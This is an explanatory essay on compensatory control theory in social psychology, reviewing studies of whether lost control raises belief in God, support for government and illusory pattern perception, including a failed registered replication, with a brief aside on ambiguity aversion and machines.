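# Compensatory control: do uncertainty and lost control make people seek structure, and would ambiguity-averse machines do the same?

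## What compensatory control theory claims and how it is tested

Compensatory control theory, from social psychology, claims that people who feel they have little control over their lives compensate by finding order elsewhere, such as in God, government, patterns or a clear social hierarchy. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, give the example of a devout Catholic who prays to God to heal her sick son. She cannot cure him herself, but she can believe that God directs what happens to him and that his illness is therefore not random. The theory predicts that this belief eases some of her distress, and that she will hold it more firmly the less she can do.

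*God and the Government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008) introduced compensatory control theory, which claims that losing control causes people to seek structure, meaning order and predictability that a person sees in the world or wants from it. Psychologists have since applied the theory to conspiracy theories, horoscopes, gender stereotypes and a taste for consumer goods with clear borders. Its causal claim is stronger than the claim that people who feel little control also tend to look for structure. Neither claim implies that a machine built or trained to dislike unknown odds would behave the same way.

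### The theory, step by step

The theory starts from people's need to believe that events have causes. Perceived control, a person's belief that their actions shape what happens to them, is one source of that belief. Someone who studies and then passes an exam, or brakes and then stops, has evidence that the world follows rules. Losing control removes some of that evidence. Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Who needs control?*, divide what follows into three stages. First, something threatens the person's belief that the world is orderly. The person then does something to restore that belief. Once it is restored, they regain a sense of control and go back to pursuing their goals.

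In this theory, control matters mostly as a means to order. In-Mind's *Sense-making through science* uses an image from the 2008 paper, a glass that is full when a person perceives enough order and stability. Personal control and outside control (by a god or a government) are interchangeable ways of filling it, so when one runs low, the other can make up the difference.

If order is the deeper motive, losing control should bother people more when they care more about order. Noordewier and Rutjens (2020) tested this in *Personal need for structure shapes the perceived impact of reduced personal control*. In their first study, 161 participants at Leiden University filled in a scale of need for structure (how much they like a clear and structured life), then recalled an event over which they had no control and rated it on seven-point scales. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher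 on need for structure rated the event 0.44 points higher for importance and 0.32 points lower for pleasantness. Two coders who read the stories without knowing the hypothesis saw no such difference, which suggests that participants with a higher need for structure had not simply recalled worse events. Need for structure also made no difference to how people rated events that they *had* controlled.

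This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that order is a more basic motive than control. A person who likes a tidy life would presumably hate a cancelled train whichever motive is more basic.

Kay, Whitson and colleagues (2009) argue in *Compensatory Control* that a lack of personal control makes people seek structure, and that threat or bad feeling in general does not. This restriction makes the theory easier to test, because an experiment that only upsets people should not change how much order they want.

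Where people grew up may also affect whether feeling a lack of control leads them to see the world as disordered. Gibbs and colleagues note that nearly all the research comes from Western countries. They propose that people who see themselves mainly as members of a group, and who are used to adjusting to others, can have little personal control without concluding that the world is disordered. Their evidence is mostly indirect and comes from studies of how people in different cultures react when they lose a choice.

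### Four ways to compensate

*Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* (Landau, Kay and Whitson, 2015) lists four strategies people use to restore perceived control to its usual level. *Diagnostic uncertainty in patients, parents, and physicians* (McKoane and Sherman, 2022) applies the list to people whose symptoms no doctor can explain. A hypothetical patient, a woman with months of unexplained pain, illustrates how the strategies differ.

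- She can bolster her personal agency, which means strengthening her belief that she has the abilities and resources to reach her goals. She might dwell on how well she runs her business.
- She can rely on an outside system that she believes is acting on her behalf. Her hospital would do, and so would God.
- She can affirm specific structure, meaning clear links between actions and outcomes in the area where she lacks control. She might settle on the rule that wheat brings the pain on and eight hours of sleep keeps it away.
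- She can affirm nonspecific structure, meaning order in some area unrelated to her illness. She might come to prefer a workplace with fixed ranks, or start to see figures in the static on a screen.

Earlier research had already documented everything on this list except nonspecific structure, which is also where the theory makes its riskiest claim. A patient who experiments with her diet or trusts a good hospital may just be trying to get better, without any special need for order. But seeing figures in static does nothing for her pain. If losing control over her health makes her more likely to see them, practical problem-solving can't be the reason, and a general wish for order becomes a serious candidate.

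Landau, Kay and Whitson go further and predict that people will accept structure even when it is bad news, such as a gloomy health prospect. McKoane and Sherman cite the directors of a programme for undiagnosed diseases at the US National Institutes of Health, who reported that people with rare diseases would generally rather learn that they have a serious disease than remain undiagnosed. This is weak evidence for the prediction, because a diagnosis concerns the illness itself and may lead to treatment. Outcomes unrelated to the original problem provide a better test. Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception*, tested several, including seeing images in visual noise and perceiving false correlations in stock-market information.

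Having so many strategies makes the theory harder to test. If they can substitute for one another, a person who loses control and shows no extra belief in God may have turned to the government or horoscopes instead, so the result doesn't refute the theory. A failed prediction counts against it only if the researchers named the outcome in advance. The 2008 experiments addressed this problem by testing a more specific prediction, that a loss of control would raise belief in God as a controller of events but not as a creator. Hoogeveen and colleagues point out that later versions of the theory blur this distinction, since a creator also gives the world a structure.

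### Where the ideas came from

Erich Fromm, a German-born psychoanalyst, made a political version of the argument in *Escape from Freedom* (1941). He argued that modern people had shed the old ties of church, guild and village, that many felt alone and powerless as a result, and that some escaped these feelings by submitting to an authority. Fromm wanted to explain the appeal of Nazism, and he based his argument on history and psychoanalysis rather than experiments.

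Experiments began with Ellen Langer, an American psychologist, who in 1975 described an "illusion of control". *Let me take the wheel* defines it as an effect in which features of games of skill, such as choosing one's own card, raise people's expectations of winning games of chance. In Langer's best-known studies, people who had picked their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2020) offers more ordinary explanations. The tickets showed different football players, letters or symbols, so the choosers may simply have liked theirs better. They may also have expected to feel worse if they gave up a ticket they had picked and it then won. Compensatory control theory doesn't depend on the lottery result, but it does depend on the idea behind it, that people can have more or less control than they believe.

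Its closest ancestor is a 1982 paper by Fred Rothbaum, John Weisz and Samuel Snyder, which distinguished primary control, where people change the world to suit themselves, from secondary control, where they adapt to the world. McKoane and Sherman summarise four kinds of secondary control. People can side with luck (illusory control), attach themselves to someone powerful (vicarious control), learn to predict what is coming (predictive control), or find a meaning in what has happened (interpretive control). A believer who trusts God with her son's illness is exercising vicarious control in these terms. Kay and his co-authors also described several strategies, but as ways of maintaining order rather than control. In *For God (or) country*, Kay, Shepherd and colleagues (2010) describe a need to believe that the world is under control, whether the controller is oneself or somebody else.

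Group-based control theory, a rival described in *To change, but not to preserve!*, also starts from the loss of personal control. It claims that people who lose control turn to groups to regain it as a "we", so they should prefer groups that can act. Compensatory control theory predicts instead that they will favour whatever supplies order, whether or not it is effective. Many real groups, such as established political parties, offer both order and the ability to act, so a finding that people under threat rally to such a group would support either theory.

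### Control, uncertainty and ambiguity

The term "lost control" often covers several different conditions. Even the definition of personal control that Gibbs and colleagues quote, the belief that one can "predict, affect, and steer events", mixes foreseeing an event with influencing it.

Lost control and uncertainty can easily occur separately. A prisoner may know what he will eat and when the lights will go out every day for the next ten years, but be unable to change any of it. He has very little control and very little uncertainty. He is also an awkward case for the theory, because his world is so orderly that his lack of control doesn't automatically threaten a belief in order. A basketball player who makes four out of five free throws has control, since her own throw decides the result, but she is still uncertain because she knows only the odds that the next one will go in.

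Uncertainty about oneself is doubt about who one is, what one values or where one belongs. A graduate with three job offers may know what each job would bring and be free to take any of them, but not know what sort of person she wants to be. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *'Not Me, but We'*, Immo Fritsche, the psychologist behind group-based control theory, holds that people act as members of groups to reduce uncertainty about themselves as well as about the world.

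In decision theory, risk is uncertainty with known probabilities, and ambiguity is uncertainty with unknown probabilities. Ambiguity and lack of control can occur separately. Someone who bets on a fair roulette wheel knows the odds but has no control over the ball. A climber's own moves decide whether she reaches the top of a route that nobody has tried, but she has no record from which to work out her chances.

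The American economist Daniel Ellsberg published the standard illustration of ambiguity aversion in 1961. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each red or black, but the player isn't told how many there are of each color. The player chooses an urn, draws a ball, and wins a prize if it is red. Many people choose urn A. When the prize is for drawing black instead, the same people choose urn A again.

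No single estimate of the odds can explain both choices. If *p* is the player's probability of drawing red from urn B, choosing A when red wins implies that *p* is below 1/2. Choosing A when black wins implies that 1 − *p* is below 1/2, so *p* must be above 1/2. This preference for known odds over unknown ones, when nothing else favours the known ones, is called ambiguity aversion. One rule that produces it, maxmin expected utility, rates each bet by its expected value under the least favourable plausible probabilities. The player has no control over either draw, so a wish for control can't explain the preference in any simple way.

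Psychologists use "ambiguity" more loosely, which matters for any comparison with machines. Gibbs and colleagues report studies in which people who felt low control viewed ambiguous situations at work more negatively. In one of these situations, a supervisor hands over several tasks at once without saying which comes first. The instruction is unclear, but it involves no bet and no probabilities, known or unknown, so we can infer little from people's dislike of it about how they would choose between Ellsberg's urns.

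### The standard experiment

The usual test exposes one group to a control threat, a task or event meant to lower perceived control, and compares it with another group on an outcome measure. The most common threat is a recall task. In Hoogeveen and colleagues' version, which took its wording from the 2008 paper, participants thought of something positive from the past few months over which they had "absolutely no" control, and described in at most 100 words what had happened and how they felt. The comparison group wrote about a positive event over which they had "total" control.

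Asking for pleasant events is a sensible precaution because most uncontrollable events that people remember are bad, and a group that has just written about a funeral differs from its comparison group in mood as well as in sense of control. Some researchers have asked for unpleasant events instead. Noordewier and Rutjens left the choice open, and in their first study they had participants follow the story with three arguments that the future is unpredictable and uncontrollable, to strengthen the threat.

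Hoogeveen and colleagues used belief in a controlling God as their outcome measure. Participants rated, on seven-point scales, how feasible it is that God "or some type of nonhuman entity" is at least partly in control of events in the universe, and how likely it is that events unfold according to that being's plan. Each participant's score was the average of the two ratings.

Participants are randomly assigned which story to write. People who feel little control over their lives might believe in a controlling God for many reasons. The belief might even cause the feeling, since someone who thinks God runs everything may report less control of their own. Random assignment rules out these explanations because the two groups differ only by chance before the writing starts. But when one group recalls having no control and the other recalls having total control, a difference between them could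 mean that the threat raised belief in God or that the happy memory of being in charge lowered it. Separating the two requires another group that writes about something neutral.

A manipulation check measures whether the writing task changes perceived control. Hoogeveen and colleagues asked participants how much control they felt over their own lives, and put the question after the items on God to avoid revealing its purpose. Asking only about the recalled event would not be enough, because people can describe a helpless moment without feeling helpless in general. In Noordewier and Rutjens's first study, participants rated their control over the recalled event at an average of 1.81 out of 7, but their control over their own lives at 4.25, slightly above the middle of the scale. That study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether recalling the event lowered the second rating. Van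 Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, came to doubt that recall tasks change felt control at all.

### How to read the results

An effect size measures how large a difference is. The measure *d* is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, a unit of spread. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points and the threatened group averages 1 point higher, *d* is 0.5. The correlation *r* is a similar measure on a scale from −1 to 1, and for two groups of equal size *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²). Landau, Kay and Whitson give an *r* of .25 for 55 pooled studies, which converts to a *d* of about 0.52.

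Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study normally counts as detecting an effect if its result is significant, meaning that a result at least that large would turn up less than one time in twenty if there were no effect. The 2008 experiment on God had nine people per group. Hoogeveen and colleagues calculated that its power was 17 per cent if the true effect was close to the estimate from the pooled studies, and 12 per cent using a lower estimate that corrects for missing studies. Significant results from samples this small can also exaggerate the effect. In a simple comparison of two groups of nine, the averages have to differ by about one standard deviation to reach significance. If the true difference is half that, every significant result in the predicted direction will be at least about twice as large as the true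 effect.

Publication bias makes this worse. Suppose twenty laboratories test an effect that doesn't exist. On average, one will get a significant result by luck. If journals publish only that result, the published record will show an effect, and averaging the published studies won't remove it.

One remedy is a registered report, in which the journal reviews and accepts the plan before anyone collects data, so the result can't influence whether the study appears or how the researchers analyse it. Hoogeveen and colleagues fixed even small decisions in advance, such as leaving out anyone who finished in less than 40 per cent of the median time.

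Hoogeveen and colleagues also reported their findings as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. A coin with an 80 per cent chance of heads would do that about 30 per cent of the time, and a fair coin about 4.4 per cent of the time, so the Bayes factor is roughly 7 in favour of the bias. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can also favour the hypothesis of no effect, so researchers can distinguish evidence that there is no effect from a lack of evidence either way. Critics object that Bayes factors are biased against small effects. Hoogeveen and colleagues reply that this happens only when the effect and the sample are both small and the hypothesis predicts a large effect. They had calculated that 185 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance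 of a Bayes factor above 10 if the lower estimate of the effect was right, and they aimed for 200 per group in each of two countries.

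## Belief in God and support for government after a loss of control

The evidence that losing control strengthens belief in God starts with the first study in *God and the Government*. Participants did the recall task, writing about a positive event over which they had either no control or total control, and then rated their belief in God. The questions described God as a controller for some participants and as a creator for others. Combined with the two kinds of memory, this made four groups of about nine people each.

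Participants who had recalled an uncontrollable event believed more strongly in God as a controller than those who had recalled a controllable one, but the two groups did not differ in their belief in God as a creator. A need for someone to be in charge explains this better than a wish for comfort, since belief in a creator can be comforting too. According to Patheos' *Out of control* (2009), a second experiment found that people who had thought about a lack of control came to believe more firmly that the universe is not random, and this explained their stronger belief in God.

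Hoogeveen and colleagues cite a test statistic for the 18 people who rated a controlling God. It converts to a *d* of about 1.1, roughly twice the average in the 55 pooled studies. That is suspiciously large for the effect of a few lines of writing on a belief that people usually hold for years.

The contrast with the creator is also weaker than it looks, because a study with so few people per group would miss an effect of the pooled size about five times out of six. It would usually find no difference in belief in a creator even if the memory had changed that belief.

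A follow-up, *On the belief in God*, tested whether anxiety drives the effect. Forty-seven participants imagined being alone at night with someone pursuing them. In one ending they saved themselves by phoning the police. In the other, meant to lower their sense of control, the police simply turned up. More anxious participants believed more in a controlling God, but only among those who heard the second ending.

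This supports the theory less than it seems to, because the researchers randomly assigned the endings but not the anxiety. People who stayed calm may have differed from the others before the story began. Patheos noticed that the calm people in the low-control group were strikingly unreligious, and suggested that people who stay calm during a frightening story may be the ones who believe least. The published article also left out the simplest result, whether the low-control group as a whole believed more. Hoogeveen and colleagues judged from the article's graph that the group probably didn't.

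Before running their own experiment, Hoogeveen and colleagues gathered the later tests of the effect on belief in a controlling God. Most had fewer than 50 participants and gave only weak evidence. Their combined effect was a *d* of 0.60, with a plausible range from 0.25 to 0.96. The one very strong result came from a conference poster, on which the threatened group appeared to average about 7.8 on a scale that stops at 7. Hoogeveen and colleagues asked for the figures and got no reply. In a study by Sinan Alper and Nebi Sümer, lost control instead reduced belief in a controlling God among people who see themselves as independent of others.

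### Government as a substitute for God

If people want someone to be in charge, a government might meet that need as well as God does. Kay and his co-authors tested this in the same 2008 paper, first with World Values Survey answers from 67 nations. People who felt they had little control over their lives were more likely to want their government to take on more responsibility. According to Patheos, this link disappeared in countries with corrupt governments.

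This fits the theory, since a corrupt government is a poor source of order. But self-interest would produce the same pattern, including the exception. People with little control over their lives often have little money too, so they would gain from a government that provided more. They would also have good reason not to give more responsibility to officials who steal.

An experiment in the paper avoided this problem by threatening people's sense of control directly. The threat made participants more resistant to political change, but only if they trusted the government. Another experiment worked in reverse, by first showing some participants a video that portrayed the government as bad at keeping order. Participants then tried to make a green circle appear on a computer screen by pressing a key. None of them controlled the circle, but those who had seen the video were more likely to report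 that they did. This is surprising because one might expect news of a failing government to make people feel more helpless.

Research on political parties has found something close to the opposite. In the first study of *Political change as group-based control*, conducted during an economic crisis, participants whose sense of control was threatened were less willing to support the main traditional opposition party than participants who had thought about having high control. An established party offers order, so compensatory control theory would predict more support for it. The result fits better with group-based control theory, which predicts that people under threat look for groups that can act. However, the threatened participants did not differ reliably from a neutral group, so the reminder of high control may have raised support for the party. The threat also did not change people's general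 sense of control over their lives, so the experiment is weak evidence for either theory.

In the 2010 follow-up, Kay and colleagues asked whether God and government can substitute for each other. They called the relationship "hydraulic": when faith in one falls, faith in the other should rise. One of their four studies surveyed Malaysian university students in the two weeks before and after the 2008 general election. Kellogg Insight's *Government or God?* (2010) describes elections as periods of uncertainty in which faith in a higher power grows stronger. But an Islamic party competes for votes in Malaysia, so a campaign there may bring religion to mind for reasons unrelated to order.

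The experiments in the follow-up are better evidence. Pacific Standard's *The Psychological Seesaw of God and Country* describes one in which 48 people in Canada read an invented news story about how stable their government was, then answered questions about God. Doubts about the government raised belief in a controlling God. Scientific American's *In God We Trust* adds that the researchers distinguished God as a controller from God as a source of meaning. They also tested the reverse direction and found that people who had read that God does not intervene in the world supported the government more.

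None of these experiments used the recall task, so doubts about that task don't apply to them directly. But their samples were also small. If the 48 Canadians were split into two equal groups, that experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.38, the lower of the two pooled estimates.

### The registered replication

Hoogeveen and colleagues repeated the 2008 experiment on God as a registered report with 829 people, 438 in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States. Aaron Kay, the lead author of the original, co-wrote the report with three others, and everyone involved agreed on the hypotheses and the analysis before data collection began. This makes it hard to blame the outcome on hostile or careless replicators. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* notes that most attempts to replicate research on control threats changed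 either the threat or the outcome measure, and names this one as an exception.

Participants in the replication answered online instead of on paper, and everyone rated God as a controller, so it could not test the contrast with a creator. The researchers also added the manipulation check, which came too late in the questionnaire to affect the main result.

The researchers chose the two countries because religion plays different roles in them. In surveys from around that time, 79 per cent of Americans said they believed in God, while 32 per cent of the Dutch believed in a personal God or a higher power. The Netherlands also has a stronger welfare state, which gives people another source of security. The researchers therefore expected the threat to have a larger effect on Americans.

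It had no detectable effect in either country. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales. "Affirmation" is the group that recalled an event over which they had total control.

| | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a controlling God, after threat | 2.55 | 3.37 |
| Belief in a controlling God, after affirmation | 2.76 | 3.20 |
| Bayes factor for no effect on belief | 5.41 | 11.16 |
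| Control over the recalled event, after threat | 2.85 | 2.32 |
| Control over the recalled event, after affirmation | 5.62 | 5.89 |
| Bayes factor for no effect on control over one's life | 8.79 | 4.06 |

The threatened group believed slightly *less* in a controlling God in the Netherlands and slightly more in the United States, where the difference of 0.17 points is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Bayes factors favour no effect over the predicted one by about five to one in the Netherlands and eleven to one in the United States. They don't simply follow the raw averages because the analysis also took account of how religious each person was.

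The questions about God seem to have measured belief as intended. People who called themselves religious scored much higher than those who didn't, and women scored much higher than men, as is common in research on religion. Participants also probably didn't see through the experiment, since only three guessed what it was testing.

The American data counted by about ten to one against the idea that the threat affects only people who are already religious, because an atheist has no God to fall back on. The Dutch data were inconclusive. There was also no strong reason to expect age to matter, because the pooled studies had found no reliable difference between students and other participants. Still, the participants averaged 58 in the Netherlands and 50 in the United States, and people of that age may have settled views about God.

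### What the failed manipulation check means

Participants followed the instructions. Those in the threat group rated their control over the recalled event about three points lower than those in the affirmation group did. One American wrote about a dinner where a neighbor quietly paid the bill, and another about a possible promotion that depended on changes in the administration.

Yet recalling such events did not make people feel less in control of their lives. The groups differed by 0.008 standard deviations in the Netherlands and 0.081 in the United States, and the Bayes factors favored no effect in both countries. This is plausible, because someone whose neighbor pays for dinner has no control over that event but has little reason to conclude that she lacks control over her life.

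The failed check limits what we can learn about the theory from the replication. Compensatory control theory predicts stronger belief in God when perceived control falls. In the replication, perceived control didn't fall, so we would expect no change in belief even if the theory were correct. Similarly, a researcher might test whether hunger makes people bad-tempered by asking half of her participants to skip a biscuit. If the two groups end up equally hungry and equally cheerful, she has learned that skipping a biscuit doesn't make people bad-tempered, but almost nothing about the effect of hunger.

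The 2008 experiment holds up much less well. It used the same instructions and reportedly showed that recalling this kind of memory raises belief in a controlling God. A replication with more than twenty times as many people per group in each country found no evidence of this effect. If the null result arose because the task doesn't lower felt control, then positive results from the same task, including the original, can't count as evidence for the theory either. Luck in a tiny sample would then be the most likely explanation for the original result.

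The strongest point in the original study's favour is a separate pilot, in which Kay and his co-authors found that the task lowered people's general sense of control. They ran this check outside the main experiment because, if believing in God restores a sense of order, people who have just affirmed that belief may no longer feel a lack of control, and a check afterwards would miss the task's effect.

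This could in principle explain why the manipulation check failed in the replication, where the questions about control came after those about God. But the threatened group did not believe in God more strongly than the other group, so there was no extra belief to restore their sense of control. Simply being asked about God might still have reassured the believers without changing their ratings. That could explain the failed check, but the prediction would still have failed because it was about the ratings.

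Another reply is that positive events don't threaten anyone. Hoogeveen and colleagues take this seriously, noting that people usually think of uncontrollable good events as luck or happy coincidence, and that many of the events in their study were mundane. I find this explanation of the task's failure plausible, but it applies equally to the 2008 experiment, which also asked for positive events, so it helps defend the theory but not the original result.

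A third possibility is that participants found it too hard to recall a suitable event. In 2017 Joris Lammers and colleagues argued that this difficulty can make recall tasks fail or even backfire. Someone who can't remember ever lacking control might reasonably conclude that she has plenty of it. In the replication, 70 participants (8.4 per cent) said they could not recall an event of the kind requested.

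Hoogeveen and colleagues checked this in two ways. When they excluded those 70 people, the data still favoured no effect, by about four to one in the Netherlands and eight to one in the United States. They then used time spent on the task as a rough measure of difficulty and tested whether the threat worked better on people who finished quickly. The data counted against this by about 125 to one in the Netherlands and 33 to one in the United States. Time is an imperfect measure, since a person may write slowly because the memory is vivid, but the two checks together leave this reply with little support.

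### Low control and belief in God in everyday life

Hoogeveen and colleagues also used the questions about control to test whether, setting aside the writing task, people who generally felt less in control believed more in a controlling God. They had planned this analysis in advance.

In the United States, people who felt less in control tended to believe in God more strongly. The link was clear but small. The correlation (Kendall's τ) was −0.144, and the data were 1,185 times more likely if there was such a link than if there was none. In pairs of Americans who differed in both felt control and belief, the one who felt less in control was the stronger believer in roughly 57 pairs out of 100. In the Netherlands, τ was −0.010, and the data were about twelve times more likely if there was no link than if there was one.

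*Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, a later article by one of the replicators, describes the American correlation as consistent with compensatory control theory. The correlation does fit the theory, but it would also appear if belief lowered people's sense of control. Hoogeveen and colleagues mention the Protestant doctrine of predestination as an example, and suggest that the two effects may reinforce each other. Poverty or illness could also produce the correlation by reducing people's control and drawing them to a church that offers help. A survey that measures control and belief only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

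The difference between the countries doesn't settle it either. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that the Dutch may find order in their government or in science instead of God. That would fit the 2010 work on substitution, but they did not measure faith in either. Belief in God may also have varied too little among the Dutch for an effect to show. At least half of the threatened Dutch group scored 1.5 or lower on a scale that starts at 1.

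### Earthquakes and wars

Real disasters threaten control far more than a writing exercise does. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest at the end of their article that churches and temples may thrive in times of war or natural disaster, even if psychologists can't reproduce the effect with a memory task.

In *Faith after an Earthquake* (2012), Chris Sibley and Joseph Bulbulia used data from a national study in New Zealand that surveyed the same people before and after the Christchurch earthquake of February 2011, which killed 185 people. Religious faith rose among people affected by the earthquake and fell in the rest of the country.

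The survey followed the same people, so the rise wasn't just due to religious people living in Christchurch. The comparison with other regions also rules out a national revival. But an earthquake kills friends, makes people afraid of dying, destroys homes, and sends neighbors to churches for food and company. Any of these could increase faith without a need for order playing a part.

The study also provides evidence on whether belief makes a loss of control easier to bear. Sibley and Bulbulia found no sign that religious people's self-rated health held up better after the earthquake, but people in the affected area who lost their faith did report a decline in health. This could mean that faith had been protecting their health, or that the people who suffered most lost both their faith and their health.

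In *Acts of God?* (2019), the Danish economist Jeanet Bentzen combined surveys of religiosity from districts around the world with records of where earthquakes had struck. People were more religious if an earthquake had recently hit nearby. The effect faded with time, but the children of immigrants from earthquake-prone places were also more religious than other children of immigrants. She reports a larger effect in districts where earthquakes are rare, which suggests that surprise matters as well as damage.

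Belief in God doesn't cause earthquakes, so reverse causation is not a serious worry. Using many places also makes it less likely that something peculiar to one city explains the result. However, the surveys questioned different people at different times, so a district may have become more religious because less religious people moved away. Bentzen thinks that people turned to religion to cope, but says she can't entirely rule out migration or the practical help that members of a congregation give one another. Coping is also broader than compensatory control, since a person can pray out of grief without doubting that the world is orderly.

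In *War Increases Religiosity* (2019), Joseph Henrich and colleagues analysed surveys of 1,709 people in Sierra Leone, Uganda and Tajikistan. People more exposed to war were more likely to take part in religious groups and rituals, even several years after the fighting. The result held when the researchers compared people from the same community, ethnic group and religion. The researchers argue that violence struck individuals almost at random, which would make the comparison close to an experiment. If fighters had tended to target families already active in a church or mosque, the result would be much weaker evidence that war makes people more religious.

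Henrich and colleagues measured what people did, which is different from whether they believed in a God who controls events. A survivor may join a congregation because its members protect and feed each other, or because war strengthens people's ties to their own group, and neither explanation is specific to compensatory control theory.

I think these studies make it fairly likely that disasters increase religiosity, but they don't establish that lost control is the reason. To show that, researchers would need to measure perceived control and belief in an orderly world before and after a disaster, and find that, among people with similar grief, fear and need for help, faith rises most in those whose sense of control falls most.

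### Money and control in 51 societies

Being short of money is a slower and more common threat to control than an earthquake. In *The Relationship Between Financial Scarcity and Perceived Control Across 51 Societies* (2025), Hilbert, Noordewier and colleagues studied 12,779 people. Those who lacked the money they needed generally felt less control over their lives, but the strength of this link varied a good deal between societies.

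Hilbert and colleagues found that the link between scarcity and a low sense of control was weaker in societies with less welfare, weaker institutions and poorer working conditions. They had expected the opposite, since a person who can't pay her rent should feel less helpless if she can count on unemployment benefits and a working court system.

One ordinary explanation for this is that people in a rich welfare state may be more likely to see being short of money as a personal failure than people in places where many others are short too. People in societies with weak institutions may also feel low control whether or not they have money, which would leave less room for scarcity to lower it. Some of the correlation may run the other way, because people who feel unable to influence their lives may be less likely to look for better-paid work.

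The result contradicts the prediction that Hilbert and colleagues drew from compensatory control theory, but the theory could also have supported the opposite prediction. In the green-circle experiment, people who doubted their government claimed more personal control. By the same reasoning, poor people who can't rely on their institutions might believe more firmly in their own control, so scarcity would weaken that belief less. Neither result gives much support to a theory that allows both predictions, unless its supporters can say beforehand when a strong government will protect people's sense of personal control and when it will replace it.

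## Patterns, superstition and conspiracy beliefs after a loss of control

Compensatory control theory also predicts that people who lose control will see order where there is none. Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky's *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* defines such perception as finding a meaningful relationship among random or unrelated things. According to UT Austin's *Loss of control leads people to seek order through superstition, ritual* (2008), the two researchers thought that a person with little control may come to believe that unseen mechanisms are secretly at work.

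Some earlier observations had suggested this. Fishermen in the Trobriand Islands, near New Guinea, had far more rituals for fishing in the deep sea, where storms came suddenly, than in shallow water. Baseball pitchers, whose position is unpredictable, are especially likely to see a link between winning and the shirt they wore. Parachutists are more likely to see a figure in visual noise just before a jump than earlier. But parachutists about to jump are frightened as well as lacking control, and either could explain the result.

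### The six experiments

Whitson and Galinsky tried to isolate the effect of control by lowering it experimentally. In some experiments participants did the recall task. In others they tried to identify concepts but got random feedback, so their answers didn't affect whether they were told they were right. One group read that the stock market was volatile. In the table, a result is significant if *p* is below .05.

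| Control threat | People | Outcome | Threatened group | Comparison | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random feedback | 29 | Need for structure | 44.9 | 38.2 | .045 |
| Random feedback | 36 | Images seen in 12 pictures of noise | 5.16 | 3.47 | .09 |
| Recall task | 41 | Belief in a superstitious link | 4.92 | 3.50 | .05 |
| Recall of a threatening event | 25 | Images seen in 10 dot patterns | 2.92 | 0.92 | .04 |
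| Recall of a threatening event | 25 | Likelihood of a conspiracy | 4.42 | 3.50 | .04 |
| News of a volatile market | 44 | Bad reports remembered about a company (true number 4) | 5.0 | 3.9 | .02 |
| Recall task | 50 | Images seen in 12 pictures of noise | 5.44 | 3.24 (affirmed), 3.47 (no recall) | .03 |
| Recall task | 50 | Likelihood of a conspiracy | 4.76 | 4.18 (affirmed), 4.20 (no recall) | .04 |

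Only the experiment on need for structure measured the wish for order, which is supposed to link losing control to seeing patterns. But its participants judged no pictures, so it can't show that those who wanted more order also saw more patterns. The comparison group also got no feedback, so it didn't experience the annoyance of seemingly arbitrary verdicts. A pretest found no effect of the task on self-esteem, but with 28 people it could easily have missed a moderate one.

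Discover's *Lacking control drives false conclusions, conspiracy theories and superstitions* describes one of the short scenarios used to test superstition. Participants imagined being a marketing executive who always stomped three times before important meetings and usually got ideas accepted. One day the executive forgot to stomp, and colleagues ignored the ideas. Participants who had recalled a lack of control saw a stronger connection between the stomping and the ideas' reception than those who had recalled full control, and they worried more about what they would do before future meetings.

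Memories of lacking control are often frightening, so Whitson and Galinsky also ran an experiment in which everyone recalled a threatening event and only the degree of control differed. Participants who recalled lacking control still saw more images in random dots, and they were more likely to suspect a conspiracy when several people's actions had an ambiguous outcome. Two raters who didn't know the hypothesis found no significant difference in how threatening the two sets of stories were, but with only 25 stories, this is weak evidence that the sets were equally threatening. The test statistic converts to a difference in threat of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, about as large as the lower pooled estimate of the control effect.

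The stock-market experiment tested for an illusory correlation, a link that people see between two unrelated things. Participants read 16 good and 8 bad reports about company A, and 8 good and 4 bad reports about company B. The proportion of bad reports was the same for both companies. But people tend to overestimate how often two rare things occur together, and here the rare things were bad news and reports about company B. Participants who had read that the market was volatile remembered an extra bad report about company B, and 25 per cent of them chose to invest in it, compared with 58 per cent of those who had read that the market was stable.

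That experiment varied uncertainty more than control, since a small investor can't control a stable market either. Ambiguity aversion would also explain part of the result. Company A had twice as many reports, so its record was better known, and an investor who dislikes unknown odds might prefer it more strongly in an unpredictable market. The false memories are harder to explain this way. Participants who remembered more bad reports were less likely to choose company B, but the test of whether those memories accounted for the effect of volatility fell just short of significance (*p* = .07).

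### What self-affirmation adds

The experiment with 50 people tested whether people see patterns to cope with a lack of control. After recalling a lack of control, participants filled in a scale about a value they had earlier picked as either the most or the least important to them. Psychologists have a standard way of making people feel secure, called self-affirmation, in which people think about their most important value. If people see patterns because lacking control distresses them, relieving that distress another way should stop them from seeing patterns. Participants who affirmed their most important value saw about as few images as people who had recalled nothing.

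This result counts against some mundane explanations, such as that recalling a bad event puts people in a suspicious frame of mind. It supports an explanation based on a motive, but not specifically a motive to restore control or order, because self-affirmation also relieves rumination and several other unpleasant states. The design also had no group that affirmed a value without first recalling a lack of control, so affirming a value may make anyone see fewer images.

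The statistics are fragile too. The *p*-values for this experiment come from comparing the threatened group with the other two combined. That is reasonable for researchers who predicted exactly this difference, but the ordinary test of whether the three groups differed at all gave *p* = .09 for the pictures and *p* = .13 for the conspiracies.

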